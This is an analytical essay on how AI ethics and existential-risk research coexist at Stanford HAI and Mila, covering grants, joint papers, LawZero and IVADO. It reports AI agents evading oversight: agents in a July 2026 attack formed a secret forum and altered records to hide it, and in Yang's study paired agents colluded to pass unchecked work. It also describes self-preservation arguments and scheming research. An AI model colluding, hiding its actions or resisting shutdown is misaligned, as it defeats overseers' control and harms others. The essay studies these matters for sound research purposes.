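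HAI and the existential-risk centres have different donors. Steve and Roberta Denning first paid for HAI's small grants, and Dalio Philanthropies funded those grants for four years. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Michelle Yee pay for the larger ones. None of these donors is known mainly for supporting work on extinction, unlike Jaan Tallinn, a donor in Cambridge, so a Stanford researcher who wanted to study loss of control had reason to look for money outside the institute.

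### What the seed grants pay for

HAI brings people together most directly through seed grants, which give a team up to $75,000 for a year. The rules in Stanford HAI's *2025 Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Seed Grants* (2025) favour teams from several disciplines. The call's priority areas include ethics, law, and interpretable, trustworthy and fair AI, but do not mention catastrophic risk or loss of control, although a proposal on either could fit under human impact. That year HAI particularly wanted projects that use AI to speed up scientific discovery.

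Every applicant must also write a page on the ethical and social problems the project could cause. A panel reads it, may ask for more, and makes a recommendation that counts in the decision. The requirement makes engineers answer questions from outside their field even if they aren't interested, which an optional seminar can't do. But the panel only reviews the project and doesn't give the team an ethicist as a partner.

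HAI publishes its seed grant winners, so one can count what it funds. The 2024 round, announced in January 2025, gave 32 teams $2.37 million (Stanford HAI, 2025). The project summaries in Stanford HAI's *Seed Grant Recipients 2024* are sorted by main subject below.

| Main subject | Projects | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction or loss of control | 0 | |
| An AI capability that could do large-scale damage | 1 | Hacking by AI compared with the best human hackers |
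| Harm from AI tools already in use | 1 | How AI-detection tools treat disabled people |
| Alignment and fairness together | 1 | A textbook on learning from human preferences |
| Borderline cases for ethics | 3 | Racist language in courtrooms; AI help with workplace messages; responsible use of AI by young people in rural India |
| Other subjects | 26 | Mostly medicine, natural science, robotics and education |

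Whether the three borderline projects count as ethics research depends on how one defines it. The courtroom project, for instance, uses AI to find discrimination by people, so the AI isn't the source of the harm. Even if all three count as ethics, 26 projects, or 81%, are still outside both communities' main concerns.

The textbook is the only project that clearly joins the two subjects. Sanmi Koyejo and five colleagues from computer science, psychology and business planned to cover ethics and fairness, and to explain how AI systems can learn what people want, including through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. This is a fairly everyday kind of alignment, and they don't discuss systems that resist control in their summary. John Tasioulas's objection to Stuart Russell's approach, that satisfying preferences misses much of what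 matters in ethics, would make a good chapter.

The grants do much better across disciplines. Eighteen of the 32 teams name investigators from different departments, and one pairs a pianist with a mechanical engineer. Landay called new collaborations the marker of the programme's success (Stanford HAI, 2021). In Stanford HAI's *Stanford AI Scholars Find Support for Innovation in a Time of Uncertainty* (2025), the computer scientist Michael Bernstein said that the grants keep alive work between departments that would otherwise be hard to sustain. Bernstein is a senior fellow of HAI and was speaking for its publicity, but his claim is plausible. It resembles the result of the Harvard experiment, in which a small push changed who applied together.

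A count of winners can't show whether HAI turned down proposals on existential risk or never received any. One round may also be untypical. The 2021 winners concentrated on bias and diversity, so a count for that year would have found more ethics projects. In the latest round HAI funded 29 of 272 teams, according to Stanford HAI's *Collaborative Coding, Better Scaling, Health Tracking* (2026). The three projects it chose to describe were about simulating survey answers, forecasting pneumonia in Ethiopia and writing code for physics. Seed grants make up about $16 million of the $60 million in grants HAI has awarded since it began. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Research Teams Receive New Hoffman-Yee Grant Funding for 2025* (2025) reports that in December 2025 the larger Hoffman-Yee grants supported work on biology, creativity and policing, among other subjects.

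### How HAI's leaders rank the risks

The grants are broadly in line with what HAI's leaders were saying at the time. In 2023 Li said that she respected the existential concern but was more concerned about risks that are "here and now", a phrase used in the headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li*. Quartz's *The 'godmother of AI' says stop worrying about an AI apocalypse* quotes her as saying at a Bloomberg conference in 2024 that the hype about human extinction was "blown out of control". Landay told India's *Economic Times* that he was not worried about superhuman intelligence and cared more about harms that people already suffer, according to Telecom Live's *Real AI threats are disinformation, bias, and lack of transparency*.

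By 2026 the emphasis had changed somewhat. Landay said in May that much less time was left to shape AI for the public good. He also argued that nobody can tell whether a system is safe or harmful without knowing what is in it. Existential-risk and AI ethics researchers alike could use this argument for openness. In August Li told Bloomberg that Silicon Valley should ask itself why people are afraid of AI, according to NetEase's *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕* (2026).

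In September, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development of the most advanced models, Li gave Bloomberg another interview. According to ITHome's *李飞飞谈 AI 安全* (2026), she said that companies' own safety tests can't replace standards set with independent bodies, universities and governments. She also said that any existential risk depends on how people choose to build, govern and use AI, and compared AI with electricity and steam engines. Most safety researchers would agree about the tests but reject the comparison, because a steam engine can't resist being turned off. In the reported remarks, Li didn't endorse a slowdown.

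Li has become more permissive about weaponizing AI, or at least more resigned to it. Gioino (2026) reports in *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles* that Li now says war has always used the latest tools. Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas had named limits on military AI as one policy that both communities could support, but Li, HAI's best-known founder, may no longer be an obvious ally on this issue.

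HAI's most substantial response to the summer's events was a public discussion in September, the first in a series called Prompt Response. The discussion began with the July attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Infobae's *¿Puede detenerse la inteligencia artificial?* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had set up a secret forum. About 700 of them joined the attack, and some altered records to hide it.

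The three speakers were Reich, the physicist Surya Ganguli and the computer scientist Diyi Yang. Yang said researchers already knew that models take shortcuts, but the scale was new. Ganguli thought large groups of agents might behave in ways that tests of a single chatbot would never reveal. Reich was most troubled by the deception. He compared companies that assess their own systems to pupils who mark their own exams. Yang described her own unpublished work, in which one agent did a job and a second was supposed to check it, but the two colluded so that the work passed without review.

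All three speakers, a philosopher and two scientists, believed that neither companies nor governments currently have the means to slow AI down, which doesn't mean that they shouldn't try. They discussed loss of control at an HAI event as a practical problem, with evidence. As the tests set out earlier assume, a panel is weak evidence of collaboration, but Yang's work is worth following. She was an investigator on four of the 32 seed grants, including the one for the textbook, and her study of colluding agents is clearly safety research.

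The attack explains this change of subject better than HAI's structure does. People across the industry were discussing the same events, and HAI's leaders would probably have discussed them even if no safety researcher had worked at the institute.

### A postdoc on existential risk

HAI had engaged with the subject before. In 2022 Vael Gates was a postdoctoral researcher at both HAI and Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), which is known for its work on nuclear weapons. The appointment was shared, but with a security centre, and it had no ethics component. The joint title also doesn't show which unit paid the salary or which donor funded it.

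Gates gave an HAI seminar that year and published a transcript of it. The advertised subject was how AI researchers see current and future AI, but Gates (2022) told the audience that the talk was really about risks from advanced AI, and set out the argument in steps:

1. **Designers can't easily specify what they want.** Programmers once trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It learned to circle in one corner and collect bonuses instead of finishing the race.
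2. **Almost any goal gives a capable system the same secondary goals.** It will do better at most tasks if it stays switched on, gains resources and improves itself. Gates took this from Nick Bostrom and quoted Russell's version, that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead.
3. **A general system with a slightly wrong goal may therefore resist correction.** If so, its developers might have only one chance to get the goal right.

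The argument depends mostly on its second step, self-preservation. The boat's score-chasing was a failure in a real system, whereas self-preservation was at that time mostly an inference about systems nobody had built. Gates acknowledged that it might not happen and asked listeners to judge the argument for themselves. Gates also cited a 2016 survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

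Gates had interviewed researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, for 40 to 60 minutes each. About 76% had heard of AI safety, but only about 39% had heard of AI alignment. When asked what worried them, the interviewees brought up bias, privacy, surveillance and manipulation, which are standard ethics topics. Gates listed these and moved on, because Gates thought the risks from very general systems were more neglected. A text that does this would reach about the second step of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's four-step scale of integration. To its credit, HAI hosted the argument even though its most senior people thought it overblown, but the seminar isn't an example of joint work.

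The earlier event is even weaker evidence. In March 2021 Etchemendy moderated a debate that HAI lists as *Does AI Pose an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2021). Stanford supplied the moderator and some of the publicity, but both teams came from the Digital Life Initiative at Cornell Tech in New York, which called the event its own inaugural debate. The announced topics included whether robots will take over and whether that worry distracts from the real danger, the people who wield the machines.

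### Safety research elsewhere at Stanford

In the talk, Gates pointed listeners to safety researchers "quite near home", at the Stanford Center for AI Safety. Kochenderfer and the computer scientist Clark Barrett lead this separate centre, which is partly funded by member companies. Much of its research aims at mathematical guarantees, for instance that a collision-avoidance system will never steer one aircraft into another. This kind of engineering safety has little to do with whether a future system might deceive its makers. Kochenderfer is also an associate director of HAI, but his project in the seed-grant round counted above was about managing urban droughts.

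The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative was closer to Gates's subject. Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist, and Paul Edwards, who studies the history of climate science, started it with students in 2020. It covered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change as well as AI, and was based among the university's international-security researchers. It ran summer fellowships for students, and a training programme for alignment researchers, now called MATS, began under its name before becoming independent. Open Philanthropy, which also supported Bostrom's institute at Oxford, helped fund both programmes. Students interested in alignment also formed their own group.

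Existential-risk research at Stanford thus grew up around different donors and professors from those at HAI. This could have happened without anyone excluding it. A donor who wants to train alignment researchers will give to the people already training them, and an institute that promises to serve all seven of Stanford's schools has little reason to build a programme around one contested danger. The result still looks much like compartmentalised coexistence, with Gates and Kochenderfer as the visible links.

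### The Center for Research on Foundation Models

Existential-risk and AI ethics researchers at HAI are most likely to meet at the Center for Research on Foundation Models, which the computer scientist Percy Liang directs. Foundation models are a natural subject for both groups because the same model may write a biased reference letter and help a hacker.

The centre introduced itself in August 2021 with a very long report, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, by Rishi Bommasani, Liang and more than a hundred colleagues. Its main idea about risk is homogenisation, in which thousands of products that depend on a few models all inherit the same defects. If twenty employers buy hiring tools from twenty suppliers that have all adapted the same model, an applicant whom that model undervalues may be rejected twenty times for the same reason. A hidden flaw in how the model pursues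 its goals would spread to the products in the same way. Fairness and alignment researchers therefore share a reason to examine the underlying model.

The report then treats the two subjects in separate chapters, which have no authors in common. The chapter on inequity and fairness, in the part on society, distinguishes biases inside the model from the harms people suffer from its use, since a biased model may do little damage in one product and a great deal in another. The chapter on AI safety and alignment, in the part on technology, considers what could go wrong if a more capable model pursued badly specified goals.

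Still, there was some overlap between the two communities. The philosopher Geoff Keeling co-wrote the safety chapter with three others, including Alex Tamkin, then a doctoral student in computer science. Tamkin also worked with Reich and others on a chapter on the ethics of scale, about when researchers should build or release such models at all. But with one or two clear exceptions like these, people from the two communities mostly did not write together. If a study like Roytburg and Miller's included the report, it would count all hundred-odd names as co-authors and greatly exaggerate the contact.

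### Marginal risk

The centre's later work on open models is a better example of a shared method. In this debate, a model is open if its developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run and change it. Openness helps outsiders check a model for bias or hidden faults, but it also lets them remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back once they are published.

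In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 colleagues published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which argues that the debate should be about marginal risk. This is the extra risk that an open model creates beyond what people can already do without it:

marginal risk = expected harm with the open model − expected harm without it

Suppose that fraudsters using email templates and closed chatbots cheat 100 people a month in a town, and an open model would raise this to 110. The marginal risk is ten additional victims a month. Critics overstate the model's effect if they blame it for all 110, but defenders can't dismiss the additional ten by saying that fraud already existed. If spam filters can be improved to stop half the additional messages, the marginal risk falls to about five victims a month.

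Kapoor and colleagues turn this into six steps. An analyst should name the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, give evidence of the risk the open model adds, assess how easily people could defend themselves against that added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties. They applied the steps to earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, biological weapons and fake intimate images, and found that most of the studies left out several steps. A study of biological weapons, for example, might show that a model gives dangerous information but not check whether a search engine gives it too. The case was stronger for fake intimate images, because open image models had made them much cheaper and easier to produce and real people were already being harmed.

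The same standard therefore covers both present and catastrophic harms, without requiring agreement about which matters more. On Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scale, this should count as the highest level of integration, a method that serves both fields. The 25 authors also wrote a single argument together instead of dividing it into chapters. They include Rumman Chowdhury, who audits algorithms for bias; Dawn Song, a computer-security researcher; and Seth Lazar, a philosopher with a fellowship at Oxford's ethics institute. But most came from ethics, policy, security or open-source software, and very few from research on existential risk.

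That may matter, because safety researchers have reasons to distrust the method. The baseline moves with each release, so if each new open model adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, every release looks harmless even though ten of them raise the risk by 63%. The demand for evidence also favours release when the feared event has never happened, since nobody can produce data on a pandemic that an AI helped to start. A supporter can reply that analysts may choose a fixed baseline and that the sixth step exists to make uncertainty explicit. A fixed baseline would show the cumulative increase, but people who accept the same definition can still disagree about who should bear the burden of proof when a release is irreversible and the possible harm is enormous.

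At HAI's discussion in September 2026, Ganguli defended open models as a way around the companies' secrecy. Reich disagreed, replying that distributing a system that amplifies harmful abilities carries risks that ordinary open-source software doesn't.

The hacking project among the seed grants could supply some of the missing evidence. Liang and the legal scholar Daniel Ho, who both co-wrote the marginal-risk paper, proposed it with the cryptographer Dan Boneh. They wanted to have top human hackers and AI systems attack the same problems under controlled conditions and record what each could do that the other couldn't. They assumed that AI fell short of human experts, but after the attack on Hugging Face they would have to measure that gap again before using it as a baseline.

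## Mila in Montreal

Mila, the Quebec Artificial Intelligence Institute, was known for responsible AI before its founder, Yoshua Bengio, began warning of catastrophic risk. At Cambridge, existential-risk researchers came before ethics researchers.

Bengio started Mila in 1993, and several Quebec universities, including the Université de Montréal and McGill, now run it jointly, according to BetaKit's *New era at Mila as Hugo Larochelle named scientific director*. Its professors hold university posts, as most of HAI's leading members do. Some also have five years of dedicated funding through chairs from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, as Brooks (2025) explains in *Advancing AI research in Canada*. Mila's *Impact Report 2024-2025* (2025) lists 197 faculty members, more than 1,200 student researchers and 725 peer-reviewed articles in about a year, so one or two joint papers would be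 a tiny part of its output.

### The Montreal Declaration

The Montreal Declaration, the best-known product of Montreal's responsible-AI tradition, came from the Université de Montréal, not Mila. The university began work on it on 3 November 2017. The university's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* describes 15 deliberation workshops over three months, with more than 500 citizens, experts and other interested people. Its *Co-construction activities (2017-2018)* lists citizen cafés in public libraries, a discussion at Haïti House and a workshop in an undergraduate course on ethics and internal security.

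Participants started from a draft based on seven values: well-being, autonomy, justice, privacy, knowledge, democracy and responsibility. Sharing4Good's *Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI* lists ten in the final text. Solidarity, inclusion, caution and environmental sustainability were added, equity replaced justice, and knowledge was dropped. Caution is the addition closest to safety research, though experts rather than citizens may have proposed it.

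The university and the province's research fund unveiled the declaration on 4 December 2018 (Mila, *Official Launch of the Montréal Declaration for Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). Eight policy recommendations accompanied the principles, according to the Ville de Montréal. The declaration is voluntary, and anyone can sign it. It is meant for people who build AI, write rules for it, or want to contest bad uses of it. The text also includes a call for politicians to "anticipate the serious risks presented by AI development" (Université de Montréal, 2021).

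A safety researcher could agree with all of this, but the declaration's main concerns were closer to those of ethics researchers. When the philosopher Marc-Antoine Dilhac presented it to a committee of the Canadian parliament, he began with automated decisions by public administrations, default options that steer people's choices, and personalised recommendations, according to openparliament.ca. The declaration is vague in the way Stix and Maas warned about, because it doesn't say how much anyone should spend on preventing extinction compared with preventing discrimination.

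### Fairness researchers and social projects

Mila's ethics research includes a study of nearly 800 measures used to assess the ethics of AI. Shalaleh Rismani, Leah Davis, Negar Rostamzadeh and AJung Moon sorted the measures by the part of a system they test and the harm they are meant to detect. According to Mila, they found that most measures concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and that most test only a model or its output. Few test how the parts of a system interact. For example, a hiring model might pass a fairness test but still lead to unfair decisions by a manager who defers to it.

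Among Mila's other members, Golnoosh Farnadi studies fairness in machine learning, and Matt Kusner studies privacy, regulation and model evaluation. Mila's *Professor Matt Kusner Appointed Canada CIFAR AI Chair* announced his chair and the renewal of Farnadi's. In November 2024, Mila and CEIMIA, another Montreal centre, published a report on gender equality in AI. They consulted more than 200 people from over 50 countries and recommended, among other things, that people harmed by discriminatory systems have access to the courts.

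Much of the institute's social work is applied. In November 2026 Mila listed eleven applied projects on its website, including Biasly, AI against Modern Slavery and First Languages AI Reality. One of them, Allia, is an AI agent that helps families of autistic children apply for financial aid. Many such applications fail because they are incomplete. Another project, AI Alignment for Inclusion, has a common AI safety term in its title, but the title alone isn't evidence that any safety researcher took part.

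### Bengio's change of direction

Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for his work on deep learning, the method behind most current AI. According to LawZero's *Yoshua Bengio*, he decided in 2023 to spend the rest of his career on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, when private companies were moving faster than he had expected towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental tasks about as well as people. That May he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

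Bengio remained scientific director of Mila for almost two more years. In March 2025 he gave up that post and the equivalent one at IVADO, a consortium of Montreal and Quebec City universities for AI research. On 28 March Mila (2025) announced that he would become its scientific advisor and that Laurent Charlin, a professor at the business school HEC Montréal, would be interim director. Bengio said his safety research took a lot of time and was hard to combine with the director's administrative duties. Nothing in the announcement suggests a disagreement over his views, though institutions rarely make such disagreements public.

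Hugo Larochelle took over on 2 September 2025. He had written his doctorate under Bengio and later led Google's AI research lab in Montreal. A seven-person committee appointed by Mila's board and its Scientific Council chose him (Mila, 2025). He told BetaKit that his priorities were to keep up the quality of research, help professors and students commercialise their work, and support new companies. He called himself "vigilant" about some aspects of AI but thought businesses were ready to adopt it widely. Two months later, Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Mila's Hugo Larochelle says academia can do what industry won't* that Larochelle was enthusiastic about joint work with ecology and health care.

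Mila's scientific leadership passed from Bengio, who was devoting his career to catastrophic risk, to Larochelle, whose aims were broader and more commercial. He may be willing to support safety research, but he is less likely than Bengio to make it a priority for the whole institute.

### LawZero

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation for safety research, on 3 June 2025. Its name refers to Isaac Asimov's Zeroth Law of robotics, which puts the protection of humanity above everything else. Mila housed and supported the project while he was setting it up. LawZero had more than 15 researchers at its launch (LawZero, 2025).

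They want to build what Bengio calls a Scientist AI. Most AI companies are working on agents, which choose and carry out the steps towards a goal they are given. An agent asked to cut a firm's electricity bill, for example, might change suppliers and turn off machines. Bengio fears that systems trained to pursue goals will also learn to deceive people or avoid being switched off whenever that helps them succeed. A Scientist AI would be non-agentic, meaning that it would have no goal of its own to pursue by acting. It would learn how the world works and answer questions, with reasoning that people could inspect.

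The Scientist AI could be used as a check on agents. Before an agent turned off a machine, for example, the Scientist AI would estimate how likely that was to hurt someone, and other software would block the action if the probability was too high. Companies already attach monitors to their agents, but in The Star's *AI pioneer launches research group to help build safer agents* (2025), Bengio said that a monitor designed much like the agent may be an inadequate check. "You don't give the keys to the prison to a criminal," he said. He had discussed the project with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their cooperation matters because a safer design protects few people if the largest companies don't use it.

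In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio lists algorithmic bias, deliberate misuse and loss of human control among the dangers that the research should reduce. The claim about bias is the least convincing. The health-care algorithm that predicted spending instead of need had no hidden goal. A perfectly honest Scientist AI could make the same prediction, and someone would still have to notice that spending was the wrong thing to predict. Mila's fairness researchers are well qualified to notice this, which would be a good reason to involve them.

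LawZero's first donors were the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Tallinn also supported the Cambridge work on extreme risks, and Open Philanthropy was a major funder of Bostrom's institute at Oxford. In August 2025 LawZero (2025) announced that the Gates Foundation, better known for its work on global health, had awarded it a grant to develop safety benchmarks and algorithms.

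Mila's most ambitious safety project therefore left the institute just as it began to grow. The official reason for a separate non-profit is to protect the research from market and government pressure. Mila is also a non-profit, but governments fund much of its work and it has 176 partner organisations, so Bengio may have wanted more independence than Mila could offer. The move makes joint work harder, because Mila's ethics researchers have no obvious say in what LawZero studies or whom it hires. A donor who cares about catastrophic risk can also now give to LawZero without supporting anything else at Mila.

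The separation is much milder than the one at Oxford, where the governance team left and the rest of the institute closed. Mila is LawZero's operating partner, and Desmarais reported in *'Godfather' of AI Yoshua Bengio launches non-profit to make AI safer* that LawZero would work from Mila's premises. Bengio is still a core member of Mila and belongs to its Scientific Council. When he stepped down as director, he was supervising dozens of master's and doctoral students at the Université de Montréal. Mila also raised almost $2 million in a year for his work on AI safety and policy. At Jussieu, laboratories that were already collaborating continued to do so even after moving to different buildings. If safety and ethics researchers at Mila were working together before LawZero, they could easily continue.

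### Critics and supporters at Mila

Some of Bengio's colleagues at Mila publicly disagreed with the statement he had signed. Blake Richards, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar wrote a reply with Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, titled *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They accept that AI could kill many people, for instance if someone connected it to nuclear weapons, but they think extinction caused by a superintelligent system acting on its own is very unlikely and shouldn't be a global priority.

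Their main argument starts from how one species wipes out another: competing for the same resources, hunting it, or changing its environment. AI does not compete with people for resources, since it depends on them for electricity, chips and repairs. A superintelligent system would understand this and have reason to keep humanity alive. That could change only if mines, ships, chip factories and power stations all ran without people. Robotics is advancing much more slowly than software, and people could intervene at each step towards full automation.

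This is a good argument against extinction next year, but a weaker one against extinction in the longer term. An AI that needs people today has no reason to keep them once machines can do their work. A checkpoint also helps only if people recognise it and are willing to stop. Brauner and Chan argue that competition pushes companies to replace human labour with AI and to release systems before testing them properly. If so, companies might pass one checkpoint after another because each step is profitable.

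Richards and colleagues also compare the case for prioritising extinction risk to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it outweighs every other problem. They rightly reject that reasoning, but most people who fear extinction from AI don't rely on it. Alan Chan, then a doctoral student at Mila, and Jan Brauner, who had both helped to draft the statement and collect signatures, argue that AI could surpass people in crucial skills within two decades. They are describing a substantial risk in the fairly near future. The two sides disagree mostly about how probable the danger is.

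They also disagree about attention. Richards and colleagues say that legislators pass only so many laws and academics can consider only so many risks, so making extinction a priority must take something from work on surveillance, bias or jobs. As an example of work on present harms they cite the Montreal Declaration. Brauner and Chan reply that both kinds of harm have common causes, such as weak accountability and ignorance of how to make AI behave as intended. They recommend four remedies:

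- public oversight of the computing power and data that developers use
- independent audits, which have already exposed bias in facial recognition and might detect a system that evades control
- human supervision of critical decisions, and no lethal autonomous weapons
- more money for safety and for research on social effects, and less for making AI more capable.

These remedies would help with many problems, but legislators would still have to choose between conflicting priorities. Richards and colleagues point out that a law against releasing powerful open models might make a rogue AI less likely but also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

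None of the three Mila critics is an ethics scholar. Richards works on computer science and neuroscience, Lajoie on mathematics, and Sridhar on computer science. The argument at Mila was therefore partly a disagreement among scientists about how to assess an uncertain danger, and it could also have happened at an institute with no ethicists. The critics also said that research on existential risk should continue, and they particularly welcomed work on giving AI a sense of ethics and on detecting manipulation.

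Neither camp seems to have suffered for its views. Lajoie's CIFAR chair was renewed, and the computer scientist David Krueger, also a core member of Mila, received a new one. *Professor David Scott Krueger Appointed Canada CIFAR AI Chair* says that his research helps reduce existential risks, "including the risk of human extinction". Sridhar went on to lead a safety programme with Bengio.

### A joint paper on systems that act

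The strongest joint paper with a Mila connection predates these changes. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023), presented at the ethics conference FAccT, urged ethics researchers to prepare for AI that acts with less and less human direction.

"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" names four characteristics that make a system more agentic, especially in combination, without defining exactly what an agent is. An automated recruiter can illustrate them.

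| Characteristic | What it means | In an automated recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | People give the goal but not the method | The employer asks for "good engineers" and the system decides what to look for |
| Directness of impact | The system acts without a person in between | It rejects applicants itself |
| Goal-directedness | It behaves as if it were pursuing a measurable target | It favours whoever is likely to stay longest |
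| Long-term planning | Its decisions depend on one another over time | It changes today's advertisements to influence who applies next year |

A factory robot may run for months without help and still not be much of an agent in this sense, because it repeats a fixed job and affects only the product in front of it.

Chan and colleagues connect these characteristics to harms that ethics researchers already study. Some harms are systemic and delayed, so each decision looks trivial even though the total harm is not. They cite evidence that a single rent-setting algorithm may have helped raise housing costs across the United States. They also draw on social media, where a recommendation system trained to keep people watching over many months has an incentive to change what they like, because users with predictable tastes are easier to satisfy. An ethics researcher would call that manipulation,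 and a safety researcher would recognise a system that pursues a badly chosen goal by means its designers didn't intend.

Power is another shared subject. Ethics researchers have long studied how automated decisions weaken individuals, such as a defendant whose judge relies on a risk score. Chan and colleagues extend this concern to whole communities, which may lose the ability to govern themselves as they hand more decisions to agentic systems. The loss of control that safety researchers fear is close to an extreme version of this process. The few people who own the systems may also gain a great deal of power, which worries both ethics and safety researchers.

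The paper also answers objections that a FAccT audience was likely to raise. One is that calling software an agent might seem to excuse the people who made it. Chan and colleagues reply that an employer can be liable for what an employee does, and that someone who thinks machines can't have agency won't notice when people give up their own. Another is that talk of increasingly capable AI makes its arrival sound inevitable. They answer that one can campaign to ban a system while studying how to limit the damage if the campaign fails, though they admit that such study can make the technology seem more inevitable. Critics also say that many AI products don't work. Chan and colleagues agree, but expect hype and money to push companies into releasing them anyway.

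This paper belongs at or near the top for integration on the scale Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use, because its framework serves both fields. It also states the disagreements openly. Its weakness is that its argument was largely a forecast, with more evidence about recommendation systems than about the more capable agents it warned of.

Chan and colleagues point out that although language models learn only to predict the next word, programmers had already connected them to other software and made them carry out tasks in several steps. This is awkward for LawZero because someone could do the same with a Scientist AI by asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then performing that action. LawZero would have to prevent this, or at least control who could use the system.

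Mila's share of the credit for the paper is less clear. Four of its 22 authors gave Mila as an affiliation, including Rismani, who later worked on the study of ethics measures. Fourteen gave Cambridge, including John Burden of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Chan, Krueger and Tegan Maharaj did most to shape the project. Krueger was then at Cambridge and Maharaj at Toronto, but both had taken their doctorates at Mila and had written together there. Mila therefore probably helped to form their partnership, but years before it produced work on ethics and safety. Both have since taken posts in Montreal, which gives them more opportunity to do such work together again.

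### The International AI Safety Report

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, a much larger joint text. Governments commissioned it after the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, and 100 experts wrote the first full edition, published in January 2025. It summarises what scientists know about the risks of advanced general-purpose AI. Mila lists its three categories as malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as job losses and harm to privacy and the environment. The report therefore covered several subjects that ethics researchers care about, and it also had a section on bias.

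The 2026 edition is narrower, concentrating on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Under malfunctions, it covers unreliable systems and loss of control but has no separate section on bias. A researcher who studies discrimination could fairly complain about that. Carina Prunkl, who has worked on algorithmic fairness, was a lead writer, so a lack of ethics expertise doesn't explain the choice. A report on new dangers may reasonably leave out older ones, but readers in government may then give the older ones less attention, as Richards and colleagues feared.

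The choice of topics also affects research funding. The Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the federal government launched at Mila's offices in November 2024, funds research and advises on policy but has no power to regulate. Research Money's *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* reports that the institute's research programme used Bengio's report as a guide when choosing its first subjects. Catherine Régis, a Mila member, co-chairs the programme. Its first ten projects received $100,000 each, according to iNFOnews' *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption*. Bengio leads one, on the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions. Others address misinformation and models that memorise private data, so the programme's idea of safety includes some present harms.

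The report is poor evidence about collaboration at Mila. Its contributors came from many countries, and a text with 100 authors can include people who never discussed each other's sections, as Stanford's report on foundation models did.

### IVADO's safety and alignment group

IVADO comes closer to a shared programme. The consortium consists of the Université de Montréal, its affiliated engineering and business schools, McGill and Université Laval. It received a $124.5 million grant for a project on robust, reasoning and responsible AI, led by Bengio, with plans to hire 48 new professors, according to India Education Diary's *Université de Montréal*. IVADO divided the research among ten groups. IVADO's *Mobilizing for safe AI* (2024) lists one group for responsible implementation and governance and another for safety and alignment, so the structure again separates the two communities.

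In March 2024 IVADO (2024) named Bengio, Chris Pal and Sridhar as leaders of the safety group. The choice was surprising because Sridhar had argued in print less than a year earlier that extinction shouldn't be a global priority, and Bengio is the best-known scientist on the other side. Bengio and Sridhar also work with Christian Gagné of Université Laval on one of the group's projects, which concerns models that represent knowledge in symbols people can read. They can share the project without settling their dispute, because someone who thinks a rogue superintelligence unlikely still has reason to want AI that people can understand.

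The group also puts bias and dangerous behaviour under one heading. IVADO's *AI Safety and Alignment*, in a copy from July 2026, lists three lines of research:

- biases and unsafe behaviour in language models
- ways of explaining what models do
- the behaviour of several AI agents that interact.

Gauthier Gidel and Aaron Courville are studying how to evaluate bias and how attackers can exploit agents that use the web. Krueger is repeating experiments on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues aims its developers don't share. Maharaj, now at HEC Montréal, has a project on tools that make models easier to interpret.

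This is joint work at the programme level, but it is heavily technical. Only one of the twelve projects has bias in its title, and none is plainly about law, history or the people whom biased systems affect. Almost all the researchers are computer scientists or engineers. The group studies bias as a fault to measure and correct in a model. That is part of AI ethics research, but it leaves out much of what the Montreal Declaration covered. A joint project with IVADO's governance group could fill that gap.

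The group's leaders are Mila researchers, but IVADO provides its structure and several of the participating universities provide the posts. Bengio remained one of the group's leaders after he stepped down as IVADO's scientific director in March 2025, as IVADO's *Yoshua Bengio to Take Over as Special Advisor and Founding Scientific Director* (2025) confirmed.

### What "safety" means at Mila in 2026

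In November 2026, Mila's website listed six strategic priorities: health, responsible AI, environment and energy, AI for science, language and images, and robotics. Safety was not listed separately. Bengio and Krueger still have their posts and students. An Abu Dhabi research institute has also agreed to open a laboratory at Mila with AI safety among its subjects, according to Zawya's *Abu Dhabi TII inks strategic partnership with Canadian AI institute*. But Mila's own safety programme deals mainly with a present harm.

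That programme is the AI Safety Studio, which Mila opened in October 2025 with funding from the Canadian AI Safety Institute (Mila, 2025). Its first project aims to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide. The staff are building external filters that detect dangerous conversations and direct users to public health services. They are also designing tests that cover a whole conversation, because a model may answer one alarming question well and still respond badly after an hour of conversation. The studio also works on aligning language models with human values.

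Simona Gandrabur, who leads the studio, calls safety "as much a social and ethical challenge as it is a technological one", and the plan includes working with teachers, health professionals and legislators. Like LawZero's method, the studio's uses a separate system to check one that people don't fully trust, but the danger is very different. A chatbot that encourages a desperate teenager does harm now, through a product already on sale, and ethics researchers could consider the problem part of their field.

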